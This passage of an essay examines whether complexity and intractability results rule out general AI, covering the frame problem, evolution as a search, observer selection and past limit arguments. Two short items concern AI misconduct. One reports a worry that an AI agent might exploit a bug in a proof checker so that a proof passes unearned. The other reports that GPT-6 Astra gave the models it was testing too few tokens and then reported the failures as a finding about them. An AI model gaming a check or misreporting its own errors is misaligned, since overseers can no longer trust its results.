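A full theory would have to identify the structure that makes natural data learnable and show that networks can use it with a feasible amount of data and computation. In terms of the parity results, it would have to show that the skills in question break into small leaps, where simple rules give some success and intermediate steps give more. It would also have to predict which skills do not break down this way, before anyone tries to train them.

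Without such a theory, nobody can guarantee that more training will produce every human ability, but the hardness theorems don't show that it won't. As Guerzhoy argues, whether machines can learn from experience depends on what our universe is like, so an argument that they can't needs evidence about it.

Barak and colleagues left open how far real tasks, such as writing programs, contain parts that resemble hidden parities. If an ability essential to general AI contained such parts, and the available data held no hints about the intermediate steps, the usual kind of training would probably fail to learn it, but nobody has identified such an ability.

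## Whether the same limits bind human minds and evolution

The simplest objection to every intractability argument is that human brains already do all the cognitive work that general AI would have to do, and a physical process produced them. So no theorem can show that such a system is impossible, or that it must run too slowly to be useful.

The objection leaves open whether engineers can find such a system. A mind could be quick to run and still very hard to find, just as the key to a good cipher is quick to use but very hard to find. Some sceptics argue that thinking itself looks intractable, while others argue only that producing a system that thinks is intractable.

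### The frame problem

Fodor's worry about thinking grew out of a technical difficulty that the AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates the difficulty with two rules. One gives an object's colour after someone paints it, and the other gives its position after someone moves it. If you paint a block blue and then carry it into the garden, the rules don't imply that it is still blue, because they don't rule out that moving a block changes its colour. Adding a rule for each property that each action leaves unchanged would fix this, but 100 actions and 1,000 properties would require nearly 100,000 extra rules. Logicians have since found compact ways to express that things stay the same by default, and the technical problem is more or less solved.

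Fodor's version is harder. Suppose a robot takes a cup from a cupboard. It has to update its beliefs about where the cup is and where any spoon in the cup is, but not its belief about the room temperature. The robot has to work out which of its beliefs to reconsider, and Fodor thought that anything could turn out to be relevant. He called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking".

A computer can check a million beliefs one at a time in a fraction of a second. The main obstacle is that beliefs also matter in combination. A million beliefs have 2^1,000,000 combinations, so a robot that had to consider them all would never act.

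One reply is that people don't consider them all either, and often miss consequences they had enough information to work out. Fodor answered that this doesn't explain how people manage to consider roughly the right ones. In *On Fodor's Problem*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that Fodor sets the standard too high by comparing thought with science. Scientists can connect almost any finding with any theory, but they do it together over decades, and one person thinking for a few seconds needn't manage as much.

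Fodor also had in mind machines that store beliefs as sentences and reason by applying rules to them. A transformer instead learns from data which earlier parts of a text matter to each later part. It may still miss something relevant, but it shows that a machine can let any part of a long text affect any other without trying every combination.

### The tractable cognition thesis

Van Rooij turned the objection from human existence into a rule for psychologists in a doctoral dissertation, *Tractable cognition*, and then in a 2008 paper. Brains are physical systems with limited time and space, so the functions they compute must be tractable. A theory that implies people routinely solve an intractable problem is wrong or incomplete.

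A common version, which *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* calls the P-cognition thesis, takes "tractable" to mean solvable in polynomial time. Van Rooij also considered a looser version, which allows exponential growth in a quantity that stays small in practice, like the 12 variables in the logistics formula that settled nearly 7,000 others.

On this view, the frame problem is evidence about Fodor's description of thinking, because people cope with the problem and so can't be solving it in its general form. The view assumes that thinking is computation, which Penrose would deny. *From Empirical Problem-Solving to Theoretical Problem-Finding Perspectives on the Cognitive Sciences* (2024) applies the same constraint to artificial systems.

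Van Rooij and colleagues therefore do not dispute that minds are tractable. Their theorem about Dr. Ingenia concerns finding a mind from examples of behaviour, and they note that the tractability requirement applies to the mind under study, not to the scientists studying it.

Children are a difficulty for van Rooij and colleagues. A newborn can't talk or play chess, but within about 20 years it behaves like an adult, largely by learning from experience. Its brain is thus an example of a feasible method for acquiring human behaviour. They could answer that a child starts with a great deal of built-in structure, and that finding that structure was the hard part. The question is then how evolution could have found it.

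### Evolution as a search

Three members of the group that proved the Ingenia Theorem had already examined evolution in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020). The paper considers three theories in which the mind avoids intractable problems because evolution equipped it with shortcuts. In the first, people use a toolbox of simple rules of thumb. In the second, the mind consists entirely of specialised modules, such as one for spotting cheaters. In the third, people make the best decision they can after allowing for the time and effort that thinking takes.

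Rich and colleagues ask how hard it would be to find such a mind. Their formal problem lists the situations a creature meets, how it perceives them, the actions it can take, and a score from 0 to 1 for each action in each situation. The task is to find a design of the right kind whose average score reaches a threshold and whose use of resources stays within a limit. The threshold can be any number above zero.

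The problem is NP-hard for all three kinds of mind. The proofs start from a puzzle called exact cover. One example is deciding whether you can choose teams from a list of three-person teams so that everyone is on exactly one team.

A perfectly rational mind, by contrast, is easy to find, because the same short program works in every environment: it tries every combination of actions and picks the best. But it would take far too long to decide anything. So the theories make thinking easy by making evolution's task hard, while classical rationality does the opposite.

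One objection is that evolution works by chance and has no goal. Rich and colleagues reply that random search can't do better than tractable computation, a standard but unproved assumption. Another possible objection is that psychologists have found many simple rules that work well. According to *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* (2019), this shows only that good rules exist for environments the researchers chose, not that a process of adaptation would find them.

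But this theorem has the same gap as the one about Dr. Ingenia. It covers every possible environment, with any pattern of scores, while life on Earth had to adapt to only one planet. Rich and colleagues suggest that the world may be "friendly" to both thinking and evolution, in that it tends to present problems that creatures can solve, and they don't claim that evolution couldn't have produced minds like ours. If the world is friendly in this way, it may be friendly to engineers too, since their data come from the same world.

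### Guerzhoy's dilemma

Guerzhoy puts the objection from human existence in its sharpest form. Suppose that the Earth is a physical system, and that a physical process on it produced creatures with human-level language. Suppose also that producing such creatures is intractable if P ≠ NP. Then one of two things must be true:

- P = NP.
- The emergence of such creatures was exponentially unlikely, and it happened here anyway.

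Guerzhoy thinks that anyone forced to choose should doubt that P ≠ NP rather than believe in an exponentially unlikely event. Such doubt is unusual among complexity theorists but respectable, whereas believing in such an event is much worse. Arguments that start from P ≠ NP may therefore beg the question.

P = NP is an odd explanation of human origins, though. If evolution succeeded without extraordinary luck, mutation and selection would themselves have to be a fast method for solving a problem as hard as 3-SAT. Leslie Valiant's formal model of evolution suggests they are much weaker than that. Selection in the model responds only to average performance, so it has the same trouble learning hidden parities as the usual way of training neural networks.

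The dilemma also leaves out a third possibility, which Guerzhoy's own objection to the Ingenia Theorem suggests. Producing minds could be intractable in general but feasible in the one case evolution faced. "Exponentially unlikely" describes how a probability shrinks as problems grow, and the Earth is a single case of fixed size. This possibility is consistent with P ≠ NP and requires no miracle. It gives sceptics little help, because engineers could also be facing an easy case.

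That leaves luck, which is less absurd than Guerzhoy's choice makes it sound.

### Observers and lucky planets

David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec have both argued that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers can probably do it too. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out a flaw in this argument. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, it would still evolve somewhere in a large enough universe, and everyone who wondered about it would live on one of those planets. They would see a history that ends in intelligence, just as they would if intelligence were common.

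Whether our existence is evidence at all depends on how we should reason from it, and philosophers haven't settled that. They have two main answers, which differ in a thought experiment where a fair coin decides whether ten or a thousand people come into existence, and you are one of them.

- Under the **self-sampling assumption**, you reason as if you were a random member of the people who exist. Somebody was going to exist either way, so the odds stay even.
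- Under the **self-indication assumption**, your existence favours hypotheses with more people in your position, so a thousand people is 100 times as likely as ten.

Under the self-indication assumption, the objection from human existence succeeds almost automatically. If evolution is easy, it produces vastly more observers like us, so we should be nearly certain that it was not extremely hard, even if other evidence made extreme difficulty look a trillion trillion times more likely. Many people find this conclusion too strong for so little evidence. The assumption also implies that if there is any chance that the world contains infinitely many observers like us, we should be certain that it does.

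Under the self-sampling assumption, our own intelligence is no evidence about how easily intelligence evolves, but other features of life on Earth are still evidence if our existence didn't require them. Suppose echolocation evolves on either 1% or 100% of planets with observers, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely. Observers can exist without bats, so finding bats on Earth makes the second hypothesis 100 times as likely as the first.

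### Octopuses, crows and the age of the Earth

Intelligence that arose outside the human line is evidence of this kind. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system, yet octopuses use tools and have good memories. Crows and ravens, whose line diverged from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools. A captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line split from ours about 100 million years ago, also use tools.

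So getting from a simple nervous system to tool use and complex learning probably didn't take extraordinary luck. But Shulman and Bostrom note that octopuses and crows may think in ways that evolution couldn't have extended to human level, much as a chess program can't grow into a general reasoner. These animals also inherited nervous systems from the same ancestor, so a lucky accident in that ancestor would have helped them all. No other line has reached human level, although this may be because the first species to get there takes over the planet and prevents others from following.

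The timing of evolution is a second source of evidence. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and will probably become too hot for life in about another billion, so people arrived roughly four fifths of the way through the habitable period. Suppose that human intelligence required several "hard steps", each of which would usually take longer than the whole period. On the rare planets where all of them happen in time, they fall more or less at random within the period. The chance that n steps all fall in the first four fifths is then 0.8ⁿ:

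| Hard steps | Chance of finishing as early as we did |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 20 | 1% |
| 100 | about 1 in 5 billion |

There were probably only a few such steps, and almost certainly no more than one in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. This counts against the idea that evolution needed constant luck. But the table limits only the number of hard steps, not how hard each one was. The economist Robin Hanson compares the steps to locks that a burglar has to pick by trial and error within an hour. If you hear only about burglars who succeeded, a lock that normally takes a million years seems to take about as long as one that normally takes ten hours.

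Our late arrival also counts against the idea that intelligence evolves very easily. The physicist Brandon Carter argued that if intelligence usually appeared quickly, we would be unlikely to find ourselves the first technological species on a planet this old.

### The conjecture that one step was pure luck

The evidence does not rule out a single very hard step between apes and people. *Computation complexity of AGI design*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a user called Squark, proposes such a step. Squark treats intelligence as a score for how well a program does across a very wide range of problems, and conjectures that finding the best program takes time exponential in the program's length. If so, evolution must have succeeded by luck, which observers would never notice.

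To fit the fossil record, the post divides intelligence into two modules. An "easy" module improved gradually through ordinary selection. A "hard" module appeared by chance in a chimpanzee-like ancestor, and selection then quickly adapted the easy module to work with it. If this is right, engineers will have to copy the hard module from the human brain, because nobody could find a better one.

The amount of computation evolution could have used indicates how much luck the conjecture needs. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that about 10²⁵ neurons are alive at any time, roughly a tenth of them in insects. Simulating a billion years of their activity in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second, depending on how detailed the simulated neurons are. The high end comes to about 3 × 10⁵¹ operations over the year. If each operation tested a different program, a blind search could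 cover all programs of up to about 170 bits, the length of 21 typed characters. Such a search would have had roughly one chance in 10²⁵⁰ of finding a hard module of only 1,000 bits.

The human genome has about six billion bits, so blind search can't explain most of what evolution produced. Selection must have worked by small improvements, each useful in itself. The conjecture requires one essential part of intelligence to have no useful partial versions, like a large hidden parity, but the post gives no direct evidence of such a part.

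Commenters also objected that engineers need a good enough program, not the best one of its length, and that exponential growth may not matter at the size of a human mind. Another commenter noted that evolution needed to succeed only once, but that brains have developed reliably from genes ever since, so researchers could study how they develop. Squark later called the post's treatment of selection effects "unforgivably oversimplified" and credited a commenter with pointing out Shulman and Bostrom's paper.

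Replying to a commenter, Squark gave theorem proving as an example of a creative task at which narrow AI fails. AI models built without copying a brain have since proved major conjectures, including the Unique Games Conjecture. Building them also took far less computation than evolution used. The largest training runs of 2025 took a few times 10²⁶ operations, less than a billionth of even the low estimate for evolution.

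Comparing engineers with evolution overstates what the engineers have achieved, because language models learn from human writing. If evolution did pass through an extremely unlikely step, the models may have picked up its results from us instead of finding them again. In that case, their success is only weak evidence about how lucky our ancestors were, but engineers don't have to repeat the search.

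## How earlier limit arguments fared as AI improved

Machines have since done several things that limit arguments seemed to rule out. In most of these cases the mathematics was correct, but people drew the wrong conclusions from it. Other limits have held.

### Perceptrons

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, a machine that learned to sort pictures. In the version that Minsky and Papert analysed, each of a set of fixed detectors looks at some of a picture's black and white pixels. An artificial neuron answers "yes" if the weighted total of the detectors' outputs is above a threshold. Learning changes only the weights.

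The best-known theorem in *Perceptrons* (1969) concerns parity, here the question of whether a picture has an odd number of black pixels. No choice of weights gives the right answer for every picture unless at least one detector looks at all the pixels. One way to prove it is this:

1. Suppose that every detector misses at least one pixel. Take one detector and pair up the pictures that differ only in a pixel it misses. In each pair one picture is odd and the other even, and the detector's output is the same for both.
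2. The detector's average output over all odd pictures therefore equals its average over all even ones.
3. The same goes for every detector, so it goes for the weighted total too.
4. If the machine computed parity correctly, the total would be above the threshold for every odd picture and never above it for an even one. The averages would then differ, which contradicts step 3.

With two pixels and a detector for each, Minsky and Papert's argument gives the famous result that a single artificial neuron can't tell whether exactly one of its two inputs is on. They also found that some weights have to grow exponentially with the size of the picture, so Guerzhoy classes their argument under intractability as well as insufficient capacity.

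The theorem covers machines with one layer of adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert also judged that networks with more layers would prove "sterile", though they called confirming or rejecting this an important research problem. Many people thought the book's criticism applied to neural networks in general, and the field attracted little money or interest in the 1970s. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation, an efficient way to compute the gradient for every layer, could train networks with layers between input and output. Their examples included small parity problems. Engineers still train nearly all neural networks with backpropagation.

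The pessimism about deeper networks was an intuition, accompanied by a theorem that didn't cover them. But the worry about parity was partly justified. Experiments by Barak and colleagues showed that ordinary training still can't find a hidden parity over many positions in a reasonable time.

### Lighthill's combinatorial explosion

Early AI programs mostly worked by searching through possibilities, and their makers were very optimistic. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, said in 1957 that machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future" (quoted in van Rooij and colleagues). He and Allen Newell also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

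The British mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI research for the UK's Science Research Council, which published his report in 1973. He blamed many of AI's disappointments on a "combinatorial explosion", in which the number of combinations a program has to consider grows exponentially as its knowledge base grows. He argued that programs that worked on a table of toy blocks would not scale up to the real world, and that programs avoided the explosion only where people had supplied detailed knowledge of the particular problem. Support for AI research in Britain fell sharply afterwards.

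Lighthill had no theorem, but the arithmetic is sound. A chess player usually has about 35 legal moves, so looking eight moves ahead, four for each side, means considering 35⁸, or about 2.3 trillion, lines of play. Alpha-beta pruning drops a move as soon as it finds one reply that refutes it. At best this cuts the number to about 3 million, but the growth is still exponential, so a program can look only twice as far ahead with the same amount of computation.

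Computers got exponentially faster too. IBM's Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, some 30 years later than Simon and Newell had predicted. Programs then learned which lines were worth examining. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, beat the leading conventional program, Stockfish, while examining about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million games, labelled by Stockfish, to predict how good each move is. It plays at grandmaster level without searching through future moves.

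Lighthill was right about the programs of his time, and blind search still leads to combinatorial explosion. He didn't foresee that programs could learn from data how to narrow the search, without people having to write in that knowledge for each problem.

### Generalised chess and Go

Ordinary chess has a finite number of positions, so in principle a table could list the best move in each. To study how the difficulty of a game grows with board size, theorists generalize it to n × n boards. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that deciding who wins from a given position in n × n chess is EXPTIME-complete, which means it is at least as hard as every problem that computers can solve in exponential time. In 1983 J. M. Robson proved the same for Go under one common version of the rules.

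These theorems are stronger than NP-hardness results because they don't depend on any conjecture. The time hierarchy theorem implies that some problems solvable in exponential time have no polynomial-time method, so an EXPTIME-complete problem can't have one. Even if P equaled NP, perfect play on large boards would be intractable.

None of this kept computers from beating human champions, as Gwern points out in reply to Myhrvold. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo did it 19 years later, in 2016, when it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. A program only has to find better moves than its human opponent, who can't play perfectly either.

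Perfect play in chess and Go is still far off, even on boards of normal size. In 2007, after 18 years of work, Jonathan Schaeffer's team proved that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, chess about 5 × 10⁴⁴ and Go about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰. By 2018, programmers had worked out perfect play for every chess position with seven pieces or fewer, and each further piece multiplies the number of positions by about a hundred.

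The gap between superhuman and perfect play can matter. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any person. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, mostly by setting up positions in which KataGo misjudged a large ring of stones, yet human amateurs could easily beat the new program. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the trick and won 14 games out of 15. An opponent who looks for cases that a program handles badly can find them, even if they almost never come up in ordinary games.

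### Protein folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. In 1969 the biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a protein couldn't find its shape by trying every possible one. With three possible angles at each of 99 links, a chain of 100 amino acids has 3⁹⁹, or about 10⁴⁷, possible shapes. Yet proteins usually fold within seconds.

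Theorists later studied a simplified model in which a protein is a string of beads on a grid and some beads repel water. The best fold is the one with the most water-repelling beads next to each other. In 1998 two groups proved that finding the best fold is NP-hard, one for flat grids and one for three-dimensional grids. Naam's 2014 essay was one of several works that used protein folding as an example of a problem that more computing power would barely help solve.

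In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won a blind test of predicting protein shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published. Its typical error in the position of the chain's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it.

The proofs cover every possible string of beads, whereas living things use proteins that fold reliably. Aaronson made this point in 2005, noting that evolution would select against chains that got stuck, though some proteins, such as the prions behind mad cow disease, go wrong. There was never much reason to think that natural proteins were typical of the model's worst cases, since a protein that folds in a second isn't a hard case in nature.

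AlphaFold also predicts a protein's fold without searching for the best one. It learned from about 170,000 known structures, and it compares a protein with its relatives in other species. Amino acids that touch often change together across these relatives, which gives clues about which parts of the chain are close together. The predictions get much worse for proteins with fewer than about 30 known relatives, as one would expect of a learned shortcut. It is therefore unclear how well such methods would do on chains unlike any in nature.

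### Automated proof

In 1936 Alonzo Church and Turing separately proved that no procedure can determine, for every logical statement, whether it follows from given axioms. A program can list all possible proofs in order of length, so it will eventually find a proof if there is one, but otherwise it will search for ever. No one can calculate the maximum length of proof that an n-symbol statement could need, because the program could then stop at that length and settle every case. Some short theorems must therefore have enormously long proofs.

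Like Gödel's theorems, this result encouraged people to think that mathematics would stay a human activity. In 2026 AI systems proved one major conjecture after another. When Anthropic asked Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis, the first attempt fell short but produced a new partial result. In August a team of Claude agents took eleven days to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, a proof-checking language. According to Anthropic, people wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal.

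In October an AI system proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Under the Riemann hypothesis, all the important zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line, while the weaker version only requires them to stay a fixed distance from the edge of the strip around that line. Human experts have worked through the proof, and one called its implications "staggering", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

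On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it after four checks:

- The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already vetted it as part of Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean.
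- The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed on their own machines.
- The theorem at the end of the code is exactly that statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
- Several separately written checking programs accept every step.

The last check matters because a proof could exploit a bug in the checker. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models had become very good at finding such bugs, and that some people worried an AI agent might use one instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner has seen no agent try this unasked. He had just written a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof.

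Alpöge worked with Claude for months and guided it as an expert. But most of the more than 370 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt each, according to reporting summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Torres also describes a human attempt, a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo that Ravi Vakil posted on the day of Alpöge's release. Readers who checked it with AI models were pointing out problems within hours.

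Church and Turing's theorem doesn't conflict with this. It rules out a single method that settles every statement, and mathematicians have no such method either. They work on statements they hope to settle, and many of these turned out to have proofs that a machine could find. Long proofs are an obstacle, though. Written versions of Alpöge's proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, so for now people can check it only by machine.

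### Limits that have held

Undecidability does affect some short, specific questions. In 2024, a group of mostly amateur mathematicians proved that, among all programs of a simple type with five internal states, the longest-running one that eventually stops takes 47,176,870 steps. If the standard axioms of mathematics are consistent, one program of the same type with fewer than 750 states never stops, but those axioms can't prove this, so neither an AI nor a person can settle the question from them.

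Exact simulation of quantum systems is another example. A full description of n interacting two-state particles generally takes 2ⁿ numbers. For 30 particles that is about 17 gigabytes, which fits in a good laptop's memory, and for 50 it is about 18 million gigabytes. Some methods use less memory, but they take exponential time in general. Chemists avoid this by using approximations, such as tracking only the electron density.

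Nobody has proved that ordinary computers must take exponential time here, and the exponential time hypothesis, which also had wide support, has been disproved. Estimates for particular sizes are even less secure. In 2019 Google estimated that a supercomputer would need 10,000 years to match what its 53-particle quantum chip did in 200 seconds. In 2022 Feng Pan, Keyang Chen and Pan Zhang did it in about 15 hours on 512 graphics processors, partly because the chip's output was so noisy that they needed only a rough match. The computing time still grew exponentially with size, but Google's estimate had assumed a less efficient method.

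Weather is harder to classify. In the simple chaotic process described earlier, each tenfold gain in precision extends a good forecast by the same amount, so better instruments always help. Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that the atmosphere is harder to predict than this, because errors in the smallest eddies spread to larger ones, and small eddies change faster than large ones. In the standard theory of turbulence, each halving of the smallest eddy size you can measure adds about 63% as much forecast time as the previous halving, so even infinitely many halvings would add only about 2.7 times as much as the first. Lorenz estimated that the limit was a little over two weeks.

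AI has made forecasts within that horizon better, with much less computation. Google DeepMind's GraphCast (2023) beat the leading European physics-based forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures of forecasts up to ten days ahead, and runs in less than a minute. But in 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim questioned the horizon. They adjusted GraphCast's starting conditions until its forecasts fitted what had happened, which cut the average error at ten days by 86% and gave useful forecasts beyond 30 days.

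They could do this only because they already knew the later weather. Some of the adjustment also corrected faults in GraphCast, since the same starting conditions helped a different AI model much less. In 2023, Tobias Selz and George Craig found that this second model doesn't reproduce the rapid growth of tiny errors that creates the horizon. The two-week limit may be too low, but the evidence so far comes from models that may be more predictable than the atmosphere.

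### Are AI systems like people?

Van Rooij and colleagues predicted in 2024 that anyone who tested AI systems rigorously and without bias would quickly find that the systems behave in qualitatively different ways from people. They added that if you think your AI is very human-like, "you are not testing it critically enough". The prediction is recent and still unsettled.

The second part makes the prediction almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can dismiss any test that a system passes. In 2025, for instance, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat for five minutes with a person and a language model at once and then say which was the person. When GPT-4.5 had instructions to play a particular character, the judges picked it 73% of the time, compared with 36% without those instructions. Defenders of the prediction could fairly say that a five-minute chat is not a rigorous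 test, but they would need to specify in advance what would be.

Marcel Binz and colleagues tried something closer to Dr. Ingenia's task. They trained a language model called Centaur on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted the choices of new participants better than psychologists' models did in nearly every experiment. That accuracy is far above the theorem's informal bar of slightly better than chance. But when Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some of the tasks with an instruction to choose option A, Centaur often still gave answers that fit the original task. It had apparently learned patterns in the answers without fully using the instructions, the kind of flaw van Rooij and colleagues expected careful tests to expose.

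So the prediction has some support as a claim about how humanlike AI is, but a system can be capable without being humanlike. AlphaGo won its second game against Lee Sedol after playing a move that it estimated a human would choose about once in 10,000 times. A system that does all the cognitive work people do would count as general AI, no matter how differently from people it worked.

Epoch AI's tests measure ability. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work, and staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees. No model met the standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of many benchmarks. But two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused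 existing ideas, settled for their first attempt, had trouble identifying the main findings and preferred their own output to better work by people.

A score of 65% means that the work met 65% of the items on the marking list. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this is still a failed task, because someone has to find and fix the rest, and the missing items may be the hardest ones. In an earlier round, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer, and it reported this as a key finding about the models. When asked for a chart in Epoch's style, Claude Fable 5.1 put in too much information for the chart to be readable.

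The scores are changing fast. In February 2026 an Epoch researcher, Anson Ho, tried to automate his own job, and AI failed every task. In the October round, which had 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 65%. Fable 5.2 scored 82% in the November report, published less than six weeks after the October one, though the tasks may not have been identical. Epoch also dropped a chart-making task from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and it now partly automates that step.

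These tasks are less exposed to contamination than public benchmarks, but they cover only desk work at one small organisation. The results are good evidence that today's best models can't yet replace such workers, but weak evidence for a mathematical limit, because the Ingenia Theorem gives no reason to expect failures at setting a token budget or designing a clear chart rather than at any other task. A limit would show up as scores that level off below 100% while models and computing power keep growing, and a few months of data can't show that.

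### Which arguments people remember

The failed cases don't show that limit arguments nearly always fail, because people are less likely to retell the cases where a limit held. They retell the story of *Perceptrons* because it makes a good story, but nobody retells the halting problem in this way, since every attempt to solve it has failed as expected. Similarly, no program can shrink every file without losing information. There are more files of n bits than there are shorter files, so two of them would have to shrink to the same one. Inventors have claimed such programs from time to time, and this counting argument was enough to dismiss their claims.

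The optimists' mistakes are just as easy to forget. Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took about 40. A list of failed forecasts of rapid progress would be at least as long as a list of failed arguments for limits, and we can't infer from either list how likely the next argument is to be wrong.

Timing also biases the sample. A claim that machines will never do something can fail on any given day, but it can never finally succeed. The arguments that have failed are therefore settled, while those that may be right stay open. The better guide is how each argument went from its mathematics to its conclusion:

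| Case | Theorem or argument | Inference | What happened | Where the inference stands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perceptrons, 1969 | One layer can't compute parity unless a detector sees every pixel | Neural networks are a dead end | Backpropagation trained deeper networks | Failed: the theorem didn't cover more layers |
| Lighthill, 1973 | Possibilities grow exponentially | AI won't scale beyond toy problems | Faster computers, then learned judgment, cut the search | Failed: programs can learn what to ignore |
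| Chess and Go | Perfect play on n × n boards takes exponential time | Machines won't beat the best people | They did, in 1997 and 2016 | Failed: winning doesn't take perfect play |
| Protein folding | Finding the best fold in a grid model is NP-hard | Predicting shapes is out of reach | AlphaFold 2 predicted most of them accurately | Failed: natural proteins aren't the worst cases |
| Automated proof | No method settles every statement | Major theorems need human mathematicians | AI systems settled famous conjectures in 2026 | Failed: the conjectures had proofs within reach |
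| Perfect play in chess and Go | As above | Nobody will play perfectly on large boards | Checkers solved; chess only up to seven pieces | Holds, with proof |
| Exact quantum simulation | Known general methods take exponential time | Ordinary computers can't do it for large systems | Better approximations and faster methods | Holds, without proof |
| Weather | Small errors spread upwards ever faster | No daily forecasts beyond about two weeks | AI improved forecasts within the horizon | Holds in practice, but the exact horizon is in dispute |
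| Human-likeness, 2024 | The Ingenia Theorem | Rigorous tests will expose AI as unlike people | Mixed results on likeness; ability rising fast | Open, and hard to refute as stated |
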